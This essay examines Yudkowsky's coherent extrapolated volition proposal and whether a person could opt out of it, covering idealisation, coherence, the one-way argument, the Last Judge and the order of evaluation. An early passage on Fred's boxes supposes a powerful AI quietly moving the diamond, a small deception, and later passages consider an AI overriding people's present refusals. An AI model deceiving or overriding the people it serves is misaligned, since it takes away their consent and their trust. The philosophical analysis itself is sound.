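# Opting out of coherent extrapolated volition, and why the order of evaluation matters

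## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and what would a person be opting out of?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what an extremely powerful artificial intelligence ought to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would predict what human beings would want if they were better informed, had thought for longer and had become more like the people they hope to be. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree, rather than obey people's current instructions or follow moral rules its programmers had picked.

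The target is so indirect because the programmers may be wrong about morality without knowing it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article on the idea, imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. They would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and everyone born afterwards would have had to live with the result. Today's programmers can't be sure their own values would look any better to their descendants, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why their vote should count more than anyone else's. So he would have the AI work out what humanity would want, rather than give it a few people's answer.

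Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to include everybody, which creates a difficulty for a person who would rather be left out. What that person would be opting out of depends on how the procedure works.

### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A decision is what a person actually chooses or says now, and a volition is what the person would choose without the errors behind the decision. A bystander who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him get the diamond.

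Knowing Fred's volition does not settle what the bystander should do. Yudkowsky lists several options: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, give him B regardless, destroy A with a flamethrower, slip the diamond into A, or let him take the empty box and learn to choose with more care. Opening the boxes leaves the choice with Fred, while destroying A takes it away. Moving the diamond gets him both the box he named and the thing he wanted, but it involves a small deception. Much of the argument about opting out is about how to act on a person's volition once it is known.

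The corrected Fred also moves further from the real one as the questions get harder. Yudkowsky next makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of study to answer, and he would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible versions of him would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Some of his present wishes would still carry over. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

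Extrapolation, or idealisation, is the step that works out a person's volition from their present mind. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for doing this a "dynamic", and acknowledges that the label guarantees nothing. One could apply it to a program that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and infers his wishes from the movement of the leaves.

### The four idealising conditions

Yudkowsky's definition is based on the wishes people would have after four changes. The simplest change is that they "knew more", which is all Fred needs in the case of the boxes. Another is that they "thought faster", which also covers thinking longer and better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.

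The condition that people "were more the people we wished we were" changes a person's character more deeply. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming that Steve hurts others. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of his hatred one day. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The plan is rejected only by Fred's own moral standards. But something has to determine which part of Fred may correct the rest, and Arbital concedes that the appeal to greater self-control raises this question without answering it.

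The last condition is that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model the person someone would become by making every choice alone in a padded cell, because people predictably influence one another and some of that influence makes them kinder. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to stay out. If the AI models people growing up in company, each person's volition is partly the work of other people, and each person leaves a mark on theirs. An AI that dropped one woman's volition from the count would still find traces of her in its predictions about her children and friends. (Arbital's later list, which concerns a single person, has only three directions of improvement: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control.)

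### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how shaky an extrapolation is, which he calls ad hoc and expected to replace. Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can predict only that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition on the matter has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. Fred could be muddled about the boxes. He might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant on finding A empty.

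Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person whose volition it is. Yudkowsky puts the person's actual decision at "ground zero". A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained. It is at medium distance if they would agree only after extended education and argument, but would then find it obvious. It is at long distance if their present self would find it completely incomprehensible. Fred's preference for box B is at short distance, and Yudkowsky classes the repudiated murder as medium.

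Distance is the measure that matters most to somebody who objects to the whole exercise. If a person disagrees with her short-distance volition, a conversation could settle the disagreement. At long distance, she cannot tell a true extrapolation of herself from a false one, so she has to trust the procedure.

### Coherence, and the easier "no"

Aggregation combines the individual volitions. In this step, the AI looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement, not countered by strong disagreement, among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point at issue. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a slight, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

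In a note in LessWrong's short wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that cohere, so the name doesn't promise that people's wishes will all agree. Arbital gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still prefer different pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. This partly answers a person who wants to be left alone, because the AI leaves everyone alone on any matter where people's volitions differ. She needs an opt-out for the remaining matters, where most other people's volitions agree but hers does not, or where her extrapolated volition agrees with theirs but she, as she is now, does not.

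Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Ruling out a narrow range of futures takes less consensus than steering humanity into one. Distance and spread weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a warning. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

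The careful consideration given to a "no" offers less protection to people who refuse than it may appear to. That "no" comes from their extrapolated selves, who may not share their present objection. It also counts against an action as a whole, for everybody, and does not exempt any one person from an action that goes ahead. A lone objector supplies one volition among billions, and no threshold is stated for how much opposition is enough.

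### An initial dynamic, not a finished society

Yudkowsky proposes CEV as an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure that the programmers set running. It is meant to find out what people want to replace it with. The replacement might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of, and it need not extrapolate anyone's volition. The programmers therefore only need a first version good enough to work out what a better version would be. If humanity's volition proves too chaotic to read, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

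A finished social order is a different thing, for which Yudkowsky's phrase is a "Nice Place to Live". He suggests what one might contain: a small set of universal background rules, comprehensible to the people under them, in place of an AI that optimises every detail of individual lives. By "rules" he means something like apparent laws of nature and not legislation. An existing example, which he would like to see repealed, is that people age and grow weaker and die. He keeps such rules out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses, and because a guess, once built in, is hard to remove. (The same caution lies behind his answer to people who ask for a guaranteed right to be left out.)

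He separated these two purposes late, and says he had been conflating them while writing the essay. He then assigned the rules about coherence and influence, including the one that makes it easier to say "no" than "yes", to the finished society. He writes that they might still appear in the initial dynamic, provided they do not make the dynamic too hard to change. So even under the proposal as it stands, a person cannot count on "no" being easier. She also has two things to opt out of, the inquiry into what humanity wants and whatever order comes out of it, and she may object to only one of them.

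Nobody has built CEV. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that his essay described what he wanted, not how to get it, and Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of a first advanced AI because even terms such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden. Recent work has not shown how to build it either. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI that helps people flourish, treats CEV as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Final research agenda #3*, a 2026 forum post by someone still pursuing a version of CEV, includes the remark that the work of turning the mathematics into something that can constrain an actual artificial agent is unfinished.

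### Three ways of being left out

People still argue about consent to it. In an October 2026 debate that Liron Shapira hosted and published as *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that Yudkowsky had not properly allowed for humanity's consent. Shapira replied that the framework already contained enough consent. This dispute is hard to settle while "leave me out" can mean several things.

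Opting out can mean abstaining, or asking that one's preferences not be counted, like a choir member who hands in a blank slip when the choir votes on next season's programme and then sings whatever the others choose. CEV as Arbital describes it does not offer this option. The AI extrapolates all living humans, including young children and uncontacted tribes, on the grounds that ignoring powerless people would be unkind, that they will have to live in the resulting future, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. These are good reasons to include people who cannot speak up, but weaker reasons to include an adult who has asked to be left out. Leaving her out might not even change the result noticeably, since Yudkowsky guesses that a rough statistical picture of humanity could be enough for the AI's purposes. The disadvantage would be hers, because withdrawing her preferences would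 also withdraw her objections.

Opting out can also mean refusing idealisation while still asking to be counted. Suppose a woman tells her solicitor to leave her house to her brother. The solicitor, who has known the family for years, is fairly sure that with more time to think she would choose her niece, but she tells him to write down what she said. She wants her wishes to take effect, so she is not abstaining. Such a refusal can be partial. A person might welcome correction about which box holds the diamond but not want anyone to predict what they would want without their temper or their religion. They would be accepting extrapolation over short distances and refusing it over longer ones. Yudkowsky leaves some room for this by saying that a volition should draw only on the desires a person would want it to draw on, though "would want" brings the idealised person back in. Taking people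 as they are can also reduce their influence under his rules, because muddled opposition counts for less.

The remaining meaning of opting out is exemption, where the group can do whatever it decides, but not to the person who opts out. Suppose the owners in a block of flats vote on a shared broadband contract. One of them argues at the meeting, corrects his sums when a neighbour points out a mistake, votes against the contract, loses, and asks to keep his own flat off it. He wanted his vote and did not mind being better informed. The choir member, by contrast, does not want to vote and does not mind being bound by the result. The woman with the will wants her wishes to count and objects only to someone improving them first.

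How much a person is asking for by opting out depends on the collective result. Broadband is easy to provide to some flats and not others. A background rule that works like a law of nature may not be so easy to divide, although one can imagine a man who asks to go on ageing after everyone else has stopped. If the rule is that nobody may assault anybody, a man who wants to be exempt is asking his neighbours to give up their protection from him.

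## What did the original proposal answer to people who want to be left out?

Yudkowsky deliberately left individual exemptions out of CEV. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, the notice announcing the CEV essay, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the expected point at which machines far outstrip human intelligence), he would assume the entire species was okay with the plan. Some readers did object, and the essay ends with his answers to their questions. His exchange with a reader named Christian Rovner bears most directly on opting out.

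### "Not over me, but over themselves"

Two passages had made Rovner very uncomfortable, though he could not say why. In one, Yudkowsky imagines finding out later that he is among the 5 per cent of people whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism, and that he threw away his one chance to free humanity. He shrugs this off as better than being dead. In the other, he imagines humanity splitting into blocs of 80 and 20 per cent, with the larger bloc voting to disenfranchise the smaller, which he calls "a real possibility".

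Yudkowsky thought Rovner believed some things are wrong no matter what anyone thinks, and disliked a procedure that put them to a vote. But an AI can find inalienable rights only in the minds of people who believe in them, and if most of extrapolated humanity does not share the belief, the majority might win. He thought programmers who wrote in a bill of rights to prevent this would be taking over the world.

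Rovner did not see why the majority had to win. Yudkowsky asked whether, if a small minority believed in an inalienable right and Rovner did not, he would want their idea to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky replied that this was "a structurally determined individual dynamic", meaning a procedure whose programmers have decided in advance that each person's volition governs that person.

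Rovner accepted that he was a pure libertarian and said he was worried about CEV's power to coerce people. He added that he did not impose his libertarianism on others, since libertarianism is about not imposing. Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind. Rovner wondered whether imposing it would mean rewiring people's minds or making them live in a society where they could not impose their will on each other. Yudkowsky meant choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable, and Yudkowsky told him that nobody had promised moral caution would be comfortable.

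Rovner had asked for less than this reply assumes. The owners in the block of flats can still run it together, voting on the roof, the lift and the garden, under a rule that nobody enters a flat without its owner's permission. A procedure could likewise let humanity decide everything except what happens to a person who refuses. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies to this version, because the programmers would have to write the protection for refusers before humanity decided anything. But they already have to choose whose minds the AI reads and how much each one counts, and he grants that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." So he needs to explain why it is worse to settle the protection of refusers in advance than to settle those questions.

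### The one-way argument

His reason is that humanity could undo the mistake of starting with a collective procedure, but not the mistake of starting with an individual one. The programmers do not know whether volitions should govern each person separately or humanity as a whole. If they start with a collective procedure, which combines everyone's volitions into a single decision, that decision can be about the procedure itself. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re*, explained to the SL4 mailing list that the collective volition is the function that decides what the AI's own code should be, rather than an outside authority that the AI tries to satisfy. If extrapolated humanity decided that each person should control their own life, the AI would rewrite itself to allow that.

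If the programmers start with an individual procedure, they have to specify what an individual is, what each one controls, and what happens when two of them want incompatible things. Each volition then decides matters within its own share. On Yudkowsky's account, the separate volitions cannot rewrite the rules about shares, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. He calls the step from collective to individual a "one-way hatch" because humanity can take it later but cannot reverse it. Programmers who are unsure which procedure is right should therefore start with the collective one.

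The programmers might be wrong about who counts. A collective procedure can begin with the human beings alive today and let the majority decide in the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. With an individual procedure, the programmers have to get that boundary right on the first try.

This argument doesn't assume that majorities are wise. Yudkowsky says he would advocate an individual procedure if it could later switch to a collective one but not the reverse. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he became less sure as he learned more. He also accepts that his caution may not excuse him. If libertarianism is correct, he writes, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even given that the switch works only one way.

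He also doubts that a life free of all unwanted influence would be good. People constantly affect each other without permission, and he thinks much of human nature, including parts worth keeping, would disappear if they stopped. People whom the majority could never affect might also stop paying attention to where humankind was going. These objections count against perfect insulation, but they have less bearing on a woman who accepts the ordinary friction of living near other people and only wants to stop a superintelligence from rearranging her life on those people's instructions.

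### Infants and people with brain damage

Yudkowsky uses the case of infants to argue for a collective start. A six-month-old's own mind contains no plan to become an adult human being. That expectation comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind, and added nothing from outside unless the infant's volition called for it, might turn the child into a "super-infant" that never became human in the usual sense. The same worry applies to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose extrapolated volitions might be too morally and socially simple to include what others would call rescue. He asks readers who fear a tyranny of the majority whether they are sure they don't want one in these cases, if the majority is 95 per cent.

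Yudkowsky does not think the answer is obvious. The civilisation of the thirty-second century might let such minds go their own way and ask who we are to judge. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone else to grow into it, as a six-year-old might have to reach the mental age of eighteen before deciding where to go next. He thinks that wrenching infants off their course would be following philosophy off a cliff. But he objects to an individual procedure because it would settle the matter in advance, whereas a collective one would leave both options open.

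The case is a good argument against handing every mind over to its own extrapolation, but a weaker one against exempting adults who ask. An infant cannot ask, so a rule that exempted only people who understood what they were refusing would leave infants in the care of their parents and everyone else. The super-infant is also a product of extrapolation, and a person who asks the AI to leave her as she is has not asked to be extrapolated. The exemption would require a test of understanding, which some people with Alzheimer's disease would pass one month and fail the next. Courts and hospitals already have to make such judgments, and their mistakes in borderline cases are no reason to ignore a refusal from someone who clearly understands what she is refusing.

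### Who can say no

CEV does have exits. They belong to humanity as a whole, to the programmers, and possibly to one appointed judge.

The original proposal gives humanity a way out through the extrapolation itself. If people's extrapolated volitions do not want to be in charge, the AI replaces itself with whatever they do want, or shuts down in an orderly way. It would do the same if it predicted that people would not want a machine without a soul to predict them. Yudkowsky prefers this to a separately added emergency exit because it covers regrets that people do not have yet: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Here "we" means humanity, so one person's predictable scream changes the rules only if enough other extrapolated people would scream too, or would care that she did.

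The programmers may stop a CEV but may not adjust it once it is running, since Yudkowsky counts that as taking over the world. Until they set the AI irrevocably in motion, they can halt the work, vote to dissolve the AI, or leave that decision to a judge. If the first version fails, Yudkowsky would also let them try another, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. He allows about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

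Yudkowsky calls his own freedom to stop "my unalienable right", but the same essay declines to give the AI a list of inalienable rights for everyone. People outside the project can refuse to help build CEV, but they still have to live with what it does.

The Last Judge would be someone the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Yudkowsky is not sure that CEV needs such a judge, and thinks it would be hard to set one up safely. The judge would also find it hard to know when to say no. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might recoil from interracial marriage, as even most abolitionists would have done. Yudkowsky considers it guaranteed that something about humanity's future will horrify us, however good that future is, so the judge has to let some horrors pass. In one of his examples, the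 judge sees weeping parents whose infants the majority had set free to go their own way, reads sage philosophical justifications for it, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI.

A single bit also cannot exempt individuals. Suppose the judge sees a future in which almost everyone flourishes but one woman lives under rules she has always refused. The judge can let that future go ahead or cancel it for everybody, but cannot approve it for everyone else and exempt her.

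Anyone who disagrees once the AI is running has even less recourse. When a reader asked about this, Yudkowsky suggested that silence would be a suitable reply. He wrote that arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly, and also harmful because you end up inventing arguments against a good answer you would otherwise have reached. Yet he does not ask anyone to defer. In his view, CEV has no moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to move his own opinions towards it. If he disagreed, he might have missed something, or he might be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. But his own extrapolated volition might also differ from humanity's, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

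If her own volition differs from humanity's, or the AI has extrapolated people wrongly, an objector may have good grounds for objecting, but she would have trouble finding that out. Yudkowsky guesses that an AI which argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they would start asking it for a philosophy instead of working one out. He wants a CEV "that will shut up and help". (He does give Fred the last word against a human friend who claims to know what Fred really wants.)

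Yudkowsky expects people to gain a more direct say as they mature. A person's current decisions already count for something in their volition. Once people are wise enough for their decisions and volitions to agree, their direct votes could replace the AI's predictions, though they would still be voting on a collective decision.

### What a majority might do

Rovner worried about an 80/20 case, in which only a fifth of humanity is nice or would become nice after extrapolation. The other four-fifths would be too selfish to vote for their own misery. But they might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The only voters who would lose by this are the fifth who care about fairness. The majority might also rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or make sure that the minority grew up selfish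 too.

Yudkowsky refuses to block this in the initial dynamic because a fix would add complexity and new chances of error, and might rule out something more sensible than it looked. If programmers are going to tamper with CEV to make it come out right, he says, they may as well abandon it. He takes a similar position on giving wiser and kinder people more weight. He strongly dislikes the idea because it smacks of disenfranchisement, but a majority of extrapolated volitions could still adopt it.

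Yudkowsky guesses that the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic will include a bill of rights, "ruling out deadly darknesses". People at that time might even make it binding on all later systems, whether or not humanity changed its mind. Most people would then complain that the initial dynamic should never have left such rights to a vote. He would still leave them out of the initial dynamic, because if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

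This guess is least comforting to the people who most need it to be true, because a majority that disenfranchises a fifth of humanity is unlikely to write a good bill of rights for them first. If three rights in ten would be wrong, that is a reason to write very few rather than none.

Russell Wallace, another subscriber to the SL4 list, made much the same point in 2005. He wanted an escape clause giving people the right to say they want no part of the path others are following and would rather take a different one. He knew that Yudkowsky was afraid of letting people add preconditions, but argued that even if a hundred would be bad, the right number need not be zero. Wilson (2005), in *Re*, agreed that it need not be zero, but was less keen on writing the clause in directly, because in theory CEV would adopt it anyway if it was a good idea.

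### Testing the one-way argument

Wilson then doubted that theory. He thought CEV's choices in practice would unavoidably depend on its initial conditions and structure, far more than Yudkowsky might like. He preferred to design the structure so that some conclusions came more easily. For Wallace's purposes, that might mean a presumption in favour of letting people go, which a majority could still overturn. Yudkowsky himself allows that different reasonable starting points might settle into different stable end points, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind as long as people end up somewhere nice. But then a collective start could settle into an order whose members see nothing wrong with binding people who refuse, even if an individual start would have led to one whose members found this unthinkable. The switch to individual control might then never happen, even though the code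 would permit it.

The claim that an individual procedure could never become collective is also open to doubt, since individuals often form collectives. If a hundred farmers each have their own well, sixty of them can agree to build a reservoir and accept majority votes about it, but they cannot make the other forty pay for it. People under an individual procedure could likewise pool their shares and set up a government, but it would have no power over anyone who stayed out.

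Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it concerns the background rules. If the programmers had drawn the boundaries badly, or left some people without a farm, the sixty could be generous with their own land but could not change the boundaries. If the rules had put an infant under the control of its own extrapolation, no number of horrified volunteers could reverse that. The programmers could add a clause allowing the rules to be rewritten if everybody agreed, but a single refusal among billions of volitions would block the change. If they lowered the threshold to 99 per cent, they would have a collective procedure again, though a very cautious one. So there are other procedures between the two that Yudkowsky compares, and they differ in how much agreement a change needs and in whether some things are protected from any majority.

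An objector is attracted to the very feature that Yudkowsky counts as a defect. She wants a procedure in which other people cannot vote her into their scheme, however many of them there are.

Yudkowsky answers that if starting collectively turns out to be a mistake, the majority of extrapolated volitions will correct it, "with no harm done". The timing supports this, because as Wilson describes the design, the AI has to work out its goals before it starts affecting the world. A well-meaning majority could therefore choose individual freedom before anyone had lived under majority rule.

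A hostile majority could make its decision much harder to reverse. Take the 80/20 split and assume for simplicity that a bare majority decides (CEV also weighs how strongly people feel). While the AI still counts the minority, the 20 need to win over slightly more than 30 of the 80, or three-eighths. Once the 80 have voted them out, bringing them back takes more than half of the 80. And if the majority has made the minority grow up selfish, there may be nobody left who wants the old rules back, in which case the next extrapolation would show general agreement and no mistake to correct.

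So a collective start can keep humanity's options open while closing off a particular person's. An exemption that she could give up at any time would keep hers open too. But if a majority could revoke the exemption, she would be no safer than without it, and if no majority could, the programmers would have made a decision that humanity could never reverse. No version of the exemption removes both risks. Yudkowsky worries more about the programmers' mistakes, while Rovner worries more about the majority's.

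Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, preferred an ongoing interaction between humanity and a superintelligence to a "final" collective volition that the AI computes in advance. "Final" is not quite fair, because Yudkowsky expects humanity to replace the initial dynamic. But continued interaction could at least reveal objections the AI had failed to predict. Objectors still could not opt out of Hibbard's own design, which uses a formula to combine everyone's happiness into one value, with more weight on unhappiness.

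### What changed after 2004

Yudkowsky called his essay "already obsolete" when he published it, having changed his mind within two days. He now separated the initial dynamic from the finished society, and he had also changed his view of compromise. He thought that if the initial dynamic always had to strike compromises, humanity might never get far from the programmers' first attempt, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if you have to compromise on how to remove it. A strong enough win might therefore have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He kept the one-way argument, repeating its principle that an initial dynamic should not start out having already taken one-way steps. But a dissenter is worse off after this change, because a strong majority could change the most basic rules without conceding anything to her.

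Yudkowsky added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. The later Arbital article still treats it as the ideal aim for an AI that people know how to align, and gives minorities more protection. A small group that strongly opposes hurting animals, for example, should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting them. The article supports this with a parliamentary model, in which a delegate with limited influence can use much of it on the decision that matters most to them. (In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that one way of setting up the bargaining would give dangerous power to people who want to harm others.) The model helps people whose objection is strong and survives extrapolation, but they have to give up influence over other decisions. Someone who only wants an exemption would have to do the same.

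The proposal still includes the Last Judge, a volunteer who looks at the result and answers 1 or 0. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome and are less tempted to override it.

The bigger change concerns the selfish majority, which is now 90 per cent of humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky would not tamper with CEV to stop one. Arbital suggests a procedure that would:

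1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets their combined volition vote yes or no on the first result.
2. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
3. The contributors' volition votes on the new result. If it votes no again, the AI shuts down safely.

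The justification for the discarding is that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally have no grounds to complain when others do so against them.

The veto here goes to a minority, the extrapolated selves of the project's sponsors. Alice, who has contributed nothing in Arbital's example, doesn't get one. If her extrapolated self is callous enough, the AI may leave parts of her out of the count, but she will still live under whatever the others decide. She would then be in the same position as the choir member who handed in a blank slip, although she never asked to be left out.

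Alice's best chance to object comes before the AI starts. One of Arbital's reasons for counting the living but not the dead is that living people are part of the present political process and can make trouble for a project that ignores them. A reader commenting below the article argues that if the purpose is to stop people fighting over AI, the default should be to give each individual enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Someone who knows she will have no way out later has an incentive to oppose the project now.

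## In what order are the questions asked, and where can a refusal enter?

The order in which questions are asked can decide the result even if nobody changes their mind. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If a waiter offers her onions or pineapple, and then her choice or mushrooms, she ends up with mushrooms. If he starts with pineapple or mushrooms and mentions onions last, she gets onions, and in general she gets whichever topping he leaves out of the first question. Arbital suggests letting her pick from all three at once, or explaining the circle to her and seeing what she then asks for. Both are reasonable, but someone has to choose how to ask her before she can answer.

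CEV involves harder questions, such as which of a person's desires to count, how far to improve the person, and whether the person agrees to any of this. Yudkowsky calls the sequence of these questions the "order of evaluation". He uses the phrase for several problems, but never for when to check whether someone refuses. His answers to those problems still limit when such a check could happen.

### Which desires go in

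Yudkowsky would have the AI ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before using that volition to help decide what kind of AI there should be. Fred hopes to lose his hatred of Steve, so the AI leaves it out first. In the opposite order, the hatred would influence the decision, perhaps including the rule about which desires to count. Yudkowsky also expects this filtering to help people agree, because some of their disputes rest on decisions they would not want their volitions to include.

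The question comes so early that Fred has to answer it more or less as he is now. The AI asks about one desire at a time and assumes that Fred will have a volition, so he can exclude his hatred from it but cannot opt out entirely. Yudkowsky does not include the earlier question of whether Fred wants anyone to work out a volition for him at all. Yudkowsky also wants the procedure to be consistent under reflection, so the improved Fred should approve of the choice of desires. If he does not, the present Fred's answer was only provisional.

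### When a prediction changes the future

CEV is supposed to look ahead for things people will come to value, and protect those things from mistakes made now. But the AI's own actions will be among the main influences on that future. Suppose it predicts that a town will clear a wood and bitterly regret it, so it decides to protect the wood. The townspeople would then never lose the wood, and so would never learn to care about it. The AI predicts this too and drops the protection, and then it predicts the regret again. An AI that recalculated every time would never finish. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he was still pondering how to order the questions to avoid an infinite recursion.

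The AI could break the loop by predicting a future in which it does nothing. But people left to themselves for a thousand years might try to modify their own brains and accidentally bliss themselves out, which Arbital gives as a reason not to trust that future.

Arbital's procedure with a contributors' veto has a similar loop. To break it, the AI first extrapolates everybody as if nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes the worry and continues as though the person had never had it. Otherwise people might adjust their wishes to avoid a veto, which would then shape the future even if nobody used it. The AI also stops the contributors from considering whether a later round would suit them better, so that they vote only on whether the result is too horrible to allow.

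This lets the AI finish the calculation. But suppose a woman's only objection to the project is that its contributors have a veto and she does not. The AI would delete that objection from its model of her before finding out what she wants. Her refusal could have an effect only if it reached the AI some way other than through the extrapolation.

### Becoming wiser without going in a circle

A reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. Yudkowsky asked how the AI could recognise who was wiser except by looking at people's own judgement of wisdom. That could easily become circular, like asking what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, when the word means nothing until you define it. The AI could instead start with what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. It could then predict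 a version of you who is wiser in that sense, ask that version for a better definition, and repeat, keeping track of how far the versions move from you.

Yudkowsky says the order of evaluation cannot be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state". The LessWrong wiki entry on his proposal, last edited in April 2026, blurs this distinction by having the AI "recursively iterate" its prediction. For the same reason, he wants CEV to extrapolate the methods people use to work gradually through moral questions for themselves. If the only method anyone knew was to consult their extrapolated volition, there would be no method to extrapolate.

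Arithmetic has the same distinction. The statement "x equals x" is true of every number, so it doesn't pick one out. The instruction "replace x with the average of x and 2/x", when repeated, can pick one out, but which one depends on the starting number. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, and soon settles at the square root of 2. Starting from −1, it settles at minus the square root of 2, which the instruction also leaves unchanged.

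The starting point therefore matters, and CEV starts with the person as they are. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", without help from the finished volition. Since the AI has to begin with the unimproved person, it could first ask whether they want their volition extrapolated.

A process that runs until it reaches a result it endorses can settle on a bad one. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a forum post about such processes, points out that a nasty CEV would also be coherent and have no desire to extrapolate further. If the process reaches a stable state by mistake, it stays there. Suppose an error in the first round produces a version of you who thinks wisdom means never reopening a settled question. The AI asks this version for a better definition of wisdom, gets the same one back, and stops. A refusal could disappear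 in the same way. If a wish to be left alone is mistaken for immaturity in the first round, the later versions of the person may all lack that wish, and the AI will find nobody who objects.

*coherent extrapolated dreaming*, another forum post, asks what starting point for extrapolation would be viable, what dynamic would be reasonable, and on what basis anyone decides. Somebody has to answer these questions before iteration can start, so iteration cannot answer them.

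### Two orders, but not all of them

If people's volitions do not agree, Yudkowsky would let the AI try again within limits. It first extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to fit together without interfering with long-distance vetoes. If that fails, it tries one different order of evaluation. If that also fails, it gives up, because humankind does not seem to want anything in the relevant sense. The AI cannot try every possible order, and it has to accept a good enough result rather than search for the most coherent one. A Last Judge checks that the answer makes sense.

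One reason for such a limit is that an AI with enough attempts would find agreement by luck. Five questions can be asked in 120 different orders. If each order had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a meaningless agreement, an AI that tried two orders would find at least one such agreement about 10 per cent of the time, and an AI that tried all 120 would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

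Yudkowsky does not say which two orders he has in mind. Suppose that in one, the AI counts people as they are if they refuse idealisation, and in the other it idealises them anyway. Yudkowsky expects people to agree more when they know more and think faster, so those who stay as they are will tend to reduce agreement. Because the AI is looking only for coherence, it would then switch to the order that ignores their refusal.

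### Ada, Ben and Cai

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Ada and Ben want a rule that would apply to them and to Cai, who refuses. The rule could harm Cai by 10 or benefit him by 5. He thinks the probability of harm is 0.8, so he calculates his expected value as 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7. The probability is actually 0.1, so his true expected value is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = +3.5. Staying out is worth 0 to him, and the rule would still work if it applied only to Ada and Ben.

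If the AI checks for refusals before it idealises anybody, Cai says no and stays out. If it idealises him first, it corrects his estimate and asks the idealised Cai, who says yes. The rule then applies to all three with Cai's idealised consent, while the actual Cai still objects. If the AI takes a majority vote on covering all three, Ada and Ben win by two to one. The AI then doesn't need Cai's consent or need to find out whether he is right about the risk.

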